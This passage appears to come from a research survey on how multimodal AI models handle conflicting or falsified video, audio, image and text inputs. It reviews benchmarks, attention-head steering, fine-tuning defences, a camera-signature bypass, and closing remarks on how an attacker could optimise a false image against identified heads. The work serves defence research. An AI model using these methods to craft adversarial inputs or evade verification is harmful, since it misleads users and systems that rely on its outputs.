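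Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the firmware's release, and suspended the service, according to a customer email quoted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. It later revoked all the certificates it had issued. As Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* explains, photographers could no longer use the certificates as proof of origin, even if they had not exploited the fault.

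Revoking a certificate only works if the verification software checks whether it has been revoked. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available tools did not do this by default. Horshack's images correctly failed verification when the check was switched on, but without it a false image could still pass weeks after Nikon had admitted the fault.

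A system that trusts signed images more than unsigned ones would have given extra weight to Horshack's picture, much as a Kalman filter gives extra weight to a false reading with a very small stated error. Even a camera without this fault could sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake picture. A missing signature also proves little, because most cameras don't sign their images and anyone can delete a signature from a file.

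## Replacing a whole video, sound or text track

A false transcript or date leaves the recording intact, but someone could also replace one of its tracks, for example by putting the sound of a church bell under a video of a barking dog. Each track is then clear and ordinary on its own, so only comparing the tracks can reveal the change. Researchers use the same kind of swap to measure how much each channel influences a model that receives three.

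### Eight combinations of three tracks

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, thunder or someone playing a guitar. Annotators recognised them 93% to 95% of the time from the video, the sound or a written passage alone. If the text were easier to recognise, a model might follow it for that reason alone. To answer a question, the model has to recognise the object or event and recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The five options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and abstention.

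Each item has a corruption vector, c = (c_v, c_a, c_t), with entries for video, audio and text. An entry is 1 if the researchers replaced that track with one about a different object, and 0 if they left it unchanged. With 255 questions, eight possible vectors and two sets of material, one real and one mostly AI-generated, the benchmark has 4,080 items.

The table gives results for the AI-generated set, in percent. "Abstention right" is the share of items where the annotators judged that the tracks supported no answer.

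| Vector | Tracks replaced | Abstention right | Correct: average of ten models | Correct: Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | None | 0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Video | 0 | 83.9 | 82.4 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Sound | 0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Text | 0 | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Video and sound | 0.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Video and text | 2.8 | 36.4 | 10.2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | Sound and text | 0.4 | 68.7 | 65.5 |
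| (1, 1, 1) | All three | 97.6 | 52.6 | 81.8 |

A model's reliance on a track is the share of its accuracy that it loses when the researchers replace only that track:

reliance = (accuracy with nothing replaced − accuracy with the track replaced) / accuracy with nothing replaced

This is 22% for text, or (90.0 − 70.5)/90.0, 7% for video and less than 1% for sound. The text may still have had an advantage, because each passage is a short story about the object and may contain more clues than the other tracks.

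Al Nazi and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average a track's effect on accuracy over every combination of the other two tracks. Sound had a negative value in seven of the ten models, but their conclusion that it actively harms most models is doubtful, because the calculation mixes two skills: giving correct facts about the object and abstaining correctly. For example, Gemini 2.0's value for sound is −24 points, and almost all of it comes from comparing its 10.2% when only the sound is genuine, mostly from correct facts, with its 81.8% when nothing is genuine, mostly from correct abstentions. The three models with positive values for sound are the three that abstained least when all the tracks were false. The low scores with only the sound genuine are better evidence, and they suggest that the models made little use of it.

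### When a model should abstain

The annotators chose abstention for about 98% of the items with all three tracks replaced, but for at most 4% of those with any two replaced. The second figure is surprising because the researchers picked each replacement independently, so two replacements normally leave three tracks about three different objects, with no majority. Al Nazi and colleagues explain that the one genuine track is enough to answer from, but nothing in the tracks indicates which one is genuine.

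The annotators probably got this information from the answer options. If the list includes a fact about the dog but none about the bell or the thunder, only the dog's track supports a listed answer. This explanation fits the results without options, where two versions of Qwen3-Omni answered about 66% of the questions with all tracks intact but only about 6% with two replaced. Outside a multiple-choice test, abstaining may therefore be sensible when two of three tracks are false, even though the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

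The next table shows how often some of the models abstained, again in percent.

| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.9 | 14.5 | 31.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 25.9 | 44.3 |
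| Phi-4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Gemini 2.0 abstained most often when it should have, but it also abstained most often when the benchmark expected an answer. Phi-4 and VideoLLaMA2 answered nearly everything. Gemini 2.5 came closest to the annotators overall, though it still gave an answer to 40% of the items for which no track was genuine. All ten models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. (GPT-4o-mini received a written description of the sound, because it can't process sound directly.)

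Asking the models to reason step by step brought eight of the ten slightly closer to the annotators' rates. But it lowered Gemini 2.0's abstention rate from 81.4% to 50.8% when all tracks were replaced and from 43.8% to 24.2% when two were. The gap between the two conditions shrank from 38 to 27 points, so the model answered more often without getting better at distinguishing the conditions.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) replaced cooking videos with blank ones and gave models the option to abstain. Most models still gave the recipe's usual next step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 9.3% of the time when the blank video lasted 10 seconds and 1.0% when it lasted 45 seconds. GPT-5-nano, which received the same number of frames regardless of the video's length, was right about 56% of the time.

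### Three tracks with three different answers

In the dissonance benchmark one answer is correct. *Beyond Text-Dominance* removes the correct answer in order to measure preference alone. It defines a model's preference for channel m as

P(ŷ ~ m | conflict(text, image, sound))

which is the probability that the model's answer ŷ agrees with m when all three channels contradict one another. Each of its 1,000 items combines a picture, a sound and a short sentence such as "the bird is squawking", all from different categories. The model has to pick what the example is mainly about from three options, one for each channel. The share of items on which it picks a channel's option is the estimate of its preference, and a model without preferences would pick each channel a third of the time.

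Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time: four versions of Gemini, two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (82%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image 72% of the time and the text 7%. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 each chose the text 52% of the time. No model chose the sound much more than a fifth of the time, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose it only 1% of the time.

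When given only two channels, all ten models preferred the image to the text, the image to the sound and the text to the sound. But when the researchers added a contradicting sound to the image and text, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 switched from favouring the image to favouring the text, which a fixed ranking of channels can't explain.

The overall preference for images seems to contradict the dissonance benchmark, where text mattered most. A likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of text, since a passage about a dog probably gives a model stronger evidence than the sentence "the dog is barking". The two studies also asked different questions and tested mostly different models.

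Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-PvP*, tested the effect of form by presenting the image as either a photograph or a written sentence on a white background, and the sound as either a real recording or a spoken sentence. The text was always a sentence. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and form, the model still followed the image most often. With a spoken sentence as the sound, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image 49.7% of the time if it was a photograph and 12.7% if it was a written sentence. Sound had the opposite pattern. With photographs as images, Google's Gemma 4 followed real recordings 0.9% of the time and spoken sentences 25.4%.

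Piao and colleagues suggest that this comes from how developers train each channel's encoder. Image encoders mostly learn what pictures show, while many audio encoders are first trained for speech recognition. If so, a model that ignores a bark swapped into the soundtrack could still follow a voice that says "dog".

The questions in *Tri-PvP* were open-ended, so a model could point out the conflict in its own words. When all three channels contained sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni avoided choosing one channel in 60.1% of its answers, usually by acknowledging the conflict or reporting all three claims. The other four models did so in 1.5% to 13.6% of theirs. The rates were below 10% in most other conditions.

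*Beyond Text-Dominance* also tested whether a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state which channel the model would follow. The classifier did little better than chance in the first 30% of the layers and improved sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through. On existing tests of false answers, a high score for the distracting channel helped to identify errors, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the researchers had specified in advance which channel was the distracting one, and this information wouldn't be available during an attack.

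### Mismatched sight and sound

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, built MMA-Bench, whose clips researchers later used to test injected speech. They selected 658 short clips with a clearly visible sound source, then made a second version of each by replacing its soundtrack with one from a different kind of clip. Each question specifies whether the model should answer from what it sees or what it hears, and on a swapped clip the two correct answers differ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

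| Model | Sight question: matching clips | Sight question: swapped sound | Sound question: matching clips | Sound question: swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B after training | 94.7 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 |

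The swap hardly affected the Gemini models' accuracy on visual questions, but they did much worse on questions about sound. Their scores on clips with matching sound and picture had hidden this weakness, because a model can guess the sound from the picture. Qwen2.5-Omni answered more sound questions correctly with a silent soundtrack (54.4%) than with the real one (46.6%).

A false caption lowered accuracy more than a false soundtrack did. When a false label such as "Vehicle" came before the question, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on matching clips fell from 76.7% to 37.8% for visual questions and from 46.6% to 12.0% for audio questions.

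For training, Chen and colleagues paired each of 1,207 other clips with ten wrong soundtracks, which gave 13,277 videos including the originals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to answer each of the two questions from the channel it concerned. Sound accuracy on swapped clips more than tripled, and accuracy on sight questions with a false caption rose to 91.9%, although the training had not included false captions. When the researchers muted the clips, the trained model answered only 16.2% of the sound questions correctly, so it had largely stopped guessing from the picture. The test had no option to abstain, so the model's other answers were wrong.

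Part of the improvement probably came from learning the task, since the training and test clips came from the same collection and sound accuracy rose by 41 points even when nothing conflicted. On a different test, AVHBench, the gain was 8.2 points for questions about sounds that the video might falsely suggest. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that models scored 75.6% on those questions with the video and 73.0% without it. The video hardly misled them, which is a reason to discount the gain.

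The trained model also learned to follow the channel named in the question, which is easier than working out which channel is false. On AVHBench's task of judging whether sound and picture match, it scored 49.57% both before and after training, which is about chance. Questions put to an attacked system usually don't name the reliable channel, so the system would need to work out which channel is false, a skill the trained model lacks.

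Other studies also find that models struggle to locate or report mismatches. *AVID* (2026) inserted mismatches between sound and picture into 11,200 long videos and asked models to locate them. The best existing model's time spans overlapped with the real ones by 26.2% on average, and a model fine-tuned for the task reached 36.1%. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) gave eight open models questions with a false detail about the sight or the sound, always with options for reporting the error. The models still failed to report many of these errors, so a missing answer option can't fully explain such failures.

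### Which frames a model receives

An attacker might also replace only part of a video. The effect then depends on sampling, because most video models receive a small selection of frames. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video with 3,600 frames, from which a model takes 16, or one every eight seconds. A replaced two-second segment has about a one-in-four chance of containing a sampled frame. If it does, less than 2% of the video makes up 6% of the model's visual input. Otherwise, the model can't detect the change.

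Even spacing makes the sampled frames predictable. Choosing their positions partly at random would make them harder to predict, and seems to barely affect accuracy on ordinary videos. In *Before It Fades* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 73.4% with evenly spaced frames and 73.5% with each of two sets of random shifts. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) documents this for the order of the answer options: 39.2% of the answers that were right in one order were wrong in at least one of nine others. Sampling can also distort comparisons between models. Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for small video models in *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* by testing them with the same sampling methods.

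The sampled frames don't all receive equal attention. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the frame that received the most attention with a black one, and in two models that position still received the most attention. Attention therefore seems to depend more on a frame's position than on its content. A false frame in that position might have an outsized effect, but attention is a poor measure of influence, so this needs a direct test.

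*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) measured influence more directly by removing the frames that contained the evidence for an answer. Leaving a model's own earlier replies out of the prompt raised its sensitivity to this removal by 10.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 16.0 for InternVL3.5-8B and 10.7 for GPT-4.1. In a long conversation, a model's earlier replies can therefore become another channel that competes with the video.

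Models that are more accurate on intact videos tend to be more reliable on manipulated ones. *INFACT* (2026) gave 14 models 16 evenly spaced frames per video and found a correlation of 0.978 between their accuracy on intact videos and their average reliability under several kinds of manipulation. Some models with similar accuracy still differed in reliability.

### Finding the channel that misled the result

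The swap experiments measure tendencies over many items, whereas Zhang and colleagues try to identify which channel caused a particular error. Their late-fusion system for recognising emotions has a separate language-model agent for each channel, working from a written account of it. The text agent gets a transcript, the sound agent gets a description of pitch, loudness and voice quality, and the vision agent gets a caption of the frame with the strongest facial expression. A fourth agent gets all three accounts, and the system adds up the four agents' confidence scores.

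An agent's output counts as potential sabotage if its top label is wrong and receives at least 70% of the agent's total confidence. The sabotage is successful if the combined answer is the same wrong label. Even then, the agent may not have caused the error, because other agents may have supported that label. Zhang and colleagues therefore report only potential sabotage. They found that it came most often from sound, while text contributed most to right answers.

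Compared with a single model that received everything, the fusion raised accuracy on television dialogues from 27% to 36% with GPT-5-nano, but lowered it from 38% to 33% on another dataset. The right emotion was among the top five up to 97% of the time, but the tests had few emotions to choose from, which made that figure easier to reach.

The diagnostic can explain errors in a labelled test set, but it is limited as a defence because it can identify a saboteur only when the right answer is known. A system in use could detect only that one agent confidently disagrees with the others, and that agent might be the only one with genuine input.

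The agents' ratings of their own input quality don't solve this problem. Suppose the text and vision agents each give "happy" 60 points and "angry" 40, while a replaced soundtrack leads the sound agent to give "angry" 95 and "happy" 5. "Angry" wins by 175 to 125. If text and vision rate their quality at 0.8, the sound agent would have to rate its own below 0.36 for "happy" to win. But the replaced soundtrack may be a clear recording of an angry person, which wouldn't justify such a low rating. If the sound agent rates its quality at 0.95, "angry" wins by 154 to 101, a larger share of the total than without the quality ratings. The agent with the combined view offers little protection, since it also receives the false sound.

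These numbers are only an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues studied natural errors, not deliberate swaps. But the dissonance benchmark supports the concern about confidence. Gemini 2.5's average confidence was 99.7% with all tracks intact, 98.5% with two replaced and 96.9% with all three replaced. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% when two tracks were replaced, so its confidence was almost useless as a warning of errors.

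A system can avoid self-assessment by comparing the channels with one another, as the odd-one-out network does, or by testing how the answer responds to changes in the input. *OmniHalluc-L* (2026) takes the second approach, altering the sound in several ways while keeping the video the same and recording how much the answer shifts. A small trained layer combines these shifts with the model's own confidence to estimate whether the answer is reliable. A large shift shows that the answer depends on the sound, but not whether the sound is genuine.

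## Training and steering models to follow the reliable channel

Designers can sometimes tell which of two conflicting channels is genuine even when the system can't. For example, a hospital can decide that an X-ray takes priority over the note that came with it. The remaining problem is to make the model follow that ranking while still using the notes that are correct.

Researchers have tried two approaches. Steering changes a model's internal calculations while it runs, and training changes its parameters beforehand.

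### Finding the heads that settle a conflict

Pan and colleagues look for the few attention heads that decide which channel wins. Their tool is activation patching, the technique of copying internal states between runs that Gao and colleagues used on audio-language models. They run each conflicting example three times: with the image and the text, with the image alone, and with the text alone. In the conflict run, they calculate a margin:

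Δ = log P(image's answer) − log P(text's answer)

This is the kind of log-odds that Barua and colleagues predict with their weighted sum, with the sign reversed. The researchers then take one head at a time and replace its output at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins. If they insert the head's output from the image-only run, the margin should rise. If they insert its output from the text-only run, the margin should fall. The two effects are

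C_V = Δ(with the image-only output) − Δ

C_T = Δ − Δ(with the text-only output)

A head's influence score is the smaller of its two effects, with negative values set to zero, averaged over the examples. A head with effects of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.5, while a head with effects of 2.0 and −0.1 scores 0. A head therefore scores high only if it can move the answer either way. The researchers call the 30 highest-scoring heads, out of more than 1,000, the arbitration heads. Ten examples were enough to find them, and the same heads worked on other benchmarks.

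To steer the model, they change these heads' attention scores before the softmax. Each token of the trusted channel gains an offset and each token of the other channel loses the same amount:

offset = α × (head's influence score / highest influence score)

Steering leaves the question's tokens unchanged. If an image token has a score of 1 and a text token has a score of 4, the image token's weight is 5%. An offset of 3 changes the scores to 4 and 1, and the image token's weight to 95%. The main experiments used an α of 30, which changes the scores in the strongest head to 31 and −26 and leaves the text token with practically no weight. This amounts to deleting the text in that head, but the text can still affect the answer through the roughly 1,000 other heads.

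### Results in both directions

The table shows results on the photographs with contradicting paragraphs that Pan and colleagues also used for their blur test, in percent.

| Model | Image's answer: unsteered | Steered to image | Image alone | Text's answer: unsteered | Steered to text | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 42.2 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 | 59.8 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 80.6 | 87.3 |
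| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 | 61.0 | 86.8 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.1 | 51.7 | 82.5 | 56.8 | 86.0 | 85.8 |

Steering towards the text works almost as well as removing the image. Steering towards the image is much less effective than removing the text, and InternVL3-8B scores 31 points lower with steering than with the text removed. If a designer is sure the text is false, deleting it is better. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the untrusted channel may be a strong baseline in tests like theirs, where someone has already named the channel to follow.

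Steering the arbitration heads raised the average share of image-based answers in these four models from 36% to 63%, while a plain instruction to answer from the image raised it to 48%. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) described an earlier steering method in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*. They run a model with an instruction to use the text and again with an instruction to use the image, average the difference between the internal states, and add a multiple of that difference to every token at one layer. Too large a multiple makes the output repetitive and meaningless. In Pan and colleagues' tests, this method reached an average of 46%, and more than half of InternVL3-8B's answers matched neither channel.

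Steering can work without selecting "arbitration heads". In Qwen3-VL-8B, offsetting all heads gave 77.1%, close to the 79.5% from offsetting only the selected ones, though offsetting 30 random heads did almost nothing. Selecting heads keeps the change to the network small. Each answer took 19% to 42% longer with steering than without it.

The two studies also found opposite preferences in some models. Both used the same 2,000 conflicts, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues offered two answer options, while Pan and colleagues let the models answer freely. InternVL3-8B gave the text's answer 21% of the time with two options and 57% of the time when answering freely. A designer who wants to correct a model's preference would have to measure it in the answer format the product uses.

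### Steering only when the channels disagree

To avoid wasting correct text, the adaptive version runs the model on each channel alone, takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens from each run, and calculates the cosine similarity s between the two sets of scores over the combined list. The lower the similarity, the stronger the steering:

α = 50 / (1 + e^((s − 0.801)/0.05))

A similarity of 0.95 gives an α of about 2, and a similarity of 0.65 gives about 48.

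The threshold of 0.801 correctly classified 83% of conflicting inputs and 74% of agreeing ones, measured on the same 200 pairs the researchers used to choose it. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 inputs conflicted, the detector would flag about 42 of them, along with 247 inputs that agree. These false alarms do limited harm if both channels support the same answer, since the model loses only what the suppressed channel would have added. In a test that varied the share of conflicts, adaptive steering kept most of the benefit of agreeing text. Pan and colleagues did not test questions that need one fact from the image and another from the text, where a false alarm could suppress one of the two facts.

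### Questions that only one channel can answer

In *MoGround*, Zhou and colleagues study a milder problem, in which the added text is irrelevant but the model changes a correct answer anyway. Testing for this requires questions that only one channel can answer. One item shows a painting of a ship and asks for the colour of the flag on its mast. The caption describes the abduction of Helen and doesn't mention the flag.

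To build the set, an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, depending on the source of the images) writes a four-option question about a captioned image. In a step called oracle filtering, an AI model then answers the question from the image alone, the caption alone and both together. A question counts as answerable only from the image if the model is right with the image alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. The rule for text questions is the same with the image and caption swapped. The filter rejected 74.5% of the candidates. Two of the researchers checked 250 of the remaining questions by hand and confirmed that about 97% were answerable only from the intended input.

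The table shows the flip rates of seven models when an irrelevant caption accompanies the image. The last three columns show how much fine-tuning reduced the flip rate on three sets of test questions, all in percent.

| Model | Correct from image alone | Flip rate | Reduction: same kind of questions | Reduction: hand-written captions | Reduction: other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 3.4 | 33 | 47 | 38 |
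| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 5.4 | 65 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 6.4 | 53 | 58 | 20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 5.9 | 73 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 9.1 | 49 | 56 | 31 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 10.8 | 47 | 47 | 39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 13.6 | 38 | 52 | 30 |

Models that read the images better were harder to distract. This isn't true by definition, because a flip rate counts only questions that the model had answered correctly. Across 70 combinations of model, type of image and channel, single-channel accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.90, with a fitted line of roughly

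flip rate = 27 − 0.26 × accuracy

The line predicts a flip rate of about 9% at 70% accuracy and 4% at 90%. Shrinking the images, which lowers accuracy within a single model, produced almost the same relation (−0.91), so differences between the models' designs can't explain the relation.

As in the blur experiments, the likely reason is the margin, meaning the gap between the right answer's score and the next best one. The margin in the image-only run, before the model received any caption, predicted which answers would flip with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92. A less accurate model tends to have small margins on more of its correct answers.

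Images can also distract models from text. On harder questions from existing benchmarks, irrelevant images flipped more answers than irrelevant text did in four models. The reverse was true of the two Qwen2.5-VL models, and InternVL3-8B showed no clear difference. In general, a model more often abandoned the channel it read less well. The newer commercial models Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 also flipped answers on the hand-written captions, which deliberately mention the wrong options. Their flip rates were 9.1% and 11.7%, compared with an average of 27.4% for the seven open models.

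### Fine-tuning against irrelevant text

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 2,050 items. For questions about the image, they removed the caption half the time, used the true caption a quarter of the time, and used a false caption that changed only the detail in question for the remaining quarter. For questions about the text, they kept both the image and the caption so that the model would not learn to ignore captions. They then added half of the resulting parameter change to the original parameters, because adding more damaged the models' other abilities.

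Averaged over models, the flip rate fell by 51%, 47% and 29% on the three test sets, with individual reductions ranging from 4% to 73%. Total accuracy with both channels rose by 4.4 and 4.7 points on the first two sets and by 0.6 points on the third, where flips were already rare. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.1 points, and the largest loss was 1.2 points, for Qwen2-VL-2B.

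In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, fine-tuning partly moved the problem to the other channel. On the third set, it lowered the model's flip rate for image questions by 39%, from 2.4% to about 1.5%, but raised the rate at which irrelevant images flipped its answers to text questions from 3.0% to 5.4%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the rate for text questions rose by only 0.3 points.

Prompting didn't help. Telling the model to judge from the image when the two inputs disagreed raised flip rates by 10% and 4% on the first two sets and barely changed them on the third. Step-by-step reasoning raised flip rates on all three.

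These gains may not carry over to attacks. Zhou and colleagues included false captions in training but tested only irrelevant ones, not adversarial text. An irrelevant caption flips an answer mainly when the margin is small. A false caption supports a particular wrong answer and can overcome a larger margin, so a model could become much more robust to irrelevant captions and still follow false ones.

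### Why one push does not repair every error

Zhou and colleagues also tried to undo individual flips by editing a model's internal state. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they found the direction that best separated flipped answers from stable ones and removed it. This repaired 3.7% of the flipped answers, while removing a random direction repaired 4.7%. Removing 20 internal features associated with flips repaired 2.8%, compared with 1.9% for random features. Copying in the internal state from an image-only run of the same question repaired 93.5%.

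This is compatible with the steering results of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who can change a model's preference with one direction for all questions, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. A preference is a tendency across many questions, and a push towards the image counts as a success whenever the answer matches the image. Repairing a flip means restoring one particular answer, such as "pink" for the flag. A direction averaged over many questions doesn't contain the colour of this flag, which the image-only state does contain.

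The arbitration heads fall somewhere in between. The offset is the same for every question, but it increases attention to the current image's tokens, which carry the missing detail. Zhou and colleagues did not test this kind of edit, so their negative result doesn't rule it out. Pan and colleagues have some evidence that it could work, since steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards the image raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 73.9% on a benchmark with irrelevant text.

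Even an effective repair has to be applied to the right questions. When Zhou and colleagues copied the image-only state into every question, the flips nearly disappeared, but accuracy on text questions fell by 27 to 70 points. The repair removed only 2% to 22% of the flips when they used a trained detector to select the questions.

### Information the model has but does not use

If copying a state from an earlier run can restore an answer, the model must have been able to extract the relevant detail from the image. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) looked for such details directly in ten models, using pictures such as a blue banana, which some models call yellow. These pictures conflict with an expectation from training, not with a second input channel, so the results apply to skewing only by analogy.

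The researchers compared each model's internal state for the blue banana with its state for a yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Simple classifiers could read the colour from early layers equally well in both cases. Success correlated with the gap between the two answers' scores in the last layer (0.847 across seven models) and hardly at all with the strength of the internal difference (0.198). The 0.847 correlation is less informative than it looks, because the study counts a success when the image's answer has the higher score in that same layer.

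The stronger evidence is that the colour was still present inside the models when they failed, but a classifier's ability to read it doesn't show that the rest of the network could use it. Steering the models towards the image gained at most 3.8 points, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2. It worked best in early layers, well before the layers where the image's answer overtook the expected one.

These findings are compatible with MoGround's correlation. Accuracy from the image alone depends on whether the model extracts a detail and gives it enough weight in the answer. A sharper image or a better encoder can help the model extract the detail, but the banana pictures suggest that a model can give a detail too little weight even after extracting it.

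### Training without naming a channel

If a model noticed contradictions in its inputs, it could report them or abstain, and no one would have to tell it which channel to trust. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) found that models mention a contradiction about 90% of the time when both pieces of evidence are text or both are images, but as little as 3% of the time when one is text and the other an image. Models did about as well with two contradicting images as with two contradicting texts, so poor vision can't be the main cause of the drop.

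They attribute the gap to attention scores that developers never had to make comparable across modalities. Suppose a model gives every image token a score of 1 and every text token a score of 4. Two image tokens on their own each get half the weight, as do two text tokens, so training on text and image examples separately wouldn't correct the difference. When one image token and one text token appear together, softmax gives the image token about 5% of the weight.

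One remedy is to put an unrelated text task and an image task in the same training example and have the model answer both. In Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the imbalance in attention by 34% and doubled the rate at which the model detected conflicts, although the training examples contained none. Training on the same material in separate examples helped little. Directly raising attention to the neglected channel, without any training, improved detection of conflicts between text and images by up to 18 points.

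Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARGO-VL*, train a model to choose which channel to follow. Each question comes in four versions: both channels right, only the image right, only the text right, and both wrong. The model earns its full reward only if it answers correctly in the first three and abstains in the fourth. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent.

| Version | Before training | After training |
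|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Only the image right | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| Only the text right | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Both wrong | 85.0 | 98.2 |

(The last row also counts as correct any answer that matches neither channel.) The small gain in the second row matters most for attacks through text. The gain may be small because of how the researchers made the conflicts. A substituted image comes from another item and may look unrelated to the question, whereas a false text might only change 2019 to 2020. Nothing in such a text indicates that it is false, so more training may not help much.

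Training on conflicting examples can also just teach a model to prefer one channel. Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three models against their original preference, and the preference shifted further as the share of conflicting examples grew. The fine-tuning against injected speech had a narrower effect and small gains.

### When the trusted channel is the false one

Steering doesn't establish which channel is reliable. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the problem to future work. Their results for Qwen3-VL-8B show what happens if the designer chooses the wrong channel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, depending on which channel is accurate.

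| | Image is right | Text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Steered to the image | 79.5 | 5.3 |
| Steered to the text | 1.3 | 86.8 |

Based on these figures, steering toward the image improves accuracy as long as the image is the false channel in fewer than about 47% of conflicts. This condition is easy to meet when errors are accidental. But an attacker who can alter the image can make it the false channel in every case, and steering then leaves the model with almost no correct answers.

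One of Pan and colleagues' benchmarks comes close to this situation. It pairs a true description (of a giraffe, for example) with a misleading picture (of a zebra). Steering Qwen3-VL-8B towards the picture lowered its accuracy from 51.2% to 9.9%. Adaptive steering would not prevent this, because a false image that contradicts the text lowers the similarity between the two channels, which makes the system steer more strongly towards the image.

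Designating a channel as trusted is therefore only as safe as the reason for trusting it, and limits on who can alter the channel are a better reason than its average accuracy. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) applies this principle to agents that act on web pages. Its defence checks what a page shows against the user's instruction, information from the browser and operating system, and lists of approved sites stored outside the page. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker controls the page's code, displayed pixels, accessibility text and origin information all at once.

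A good record is only a limited reason to trust a channel. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a network of AI agents learned during a warm-up period which members to trust, then kept those ratings fixed. An attacker who answered correctly during the warm-up did far more damage afterwards than it would have done if the network had no defence. Occasional random checks after the warm-up countered this attack effectively. A multimodal system that ranks its channels once, on clean data, might need similar checks.

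### Attackers who know the defence

*TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of defences for systems that retrieve documents, describes the usual standard for such tests, which is to use an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and optimises against it. Success against older attacks alone does not show that a defence works. One detector in the study relied on finding the user's exact question in a malicious document and failed when the attacker left it out.

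None of the steering and training methods for language models described here has met this standard. The tests of arbitration heads, the earlier steering method, MoGround's fine-tuning, mixed training examples and *CARGO-VL* all used fixed sets of questions. *Hallucination as Exploit* included attacks on trusted and untrusted channels together. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* tested FlowGuard, which compares single-channel and joint predictions, against an attacker who tried to keep those predictions looking normal. But that attacker optimised a substitute for the detector's score and aimed to obtain harmful responses, not to make one channel override another. Tests of the odd-one-out network for sensor fusion used an attacker who had full knowledge of the network but altered only one channel.

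Such a test would be fairly easy to set up for arbitration heads. An attacker with a copy of an open model could use ten examples to find the same 30 heads, then optimise a false image to maximise its effect through them.
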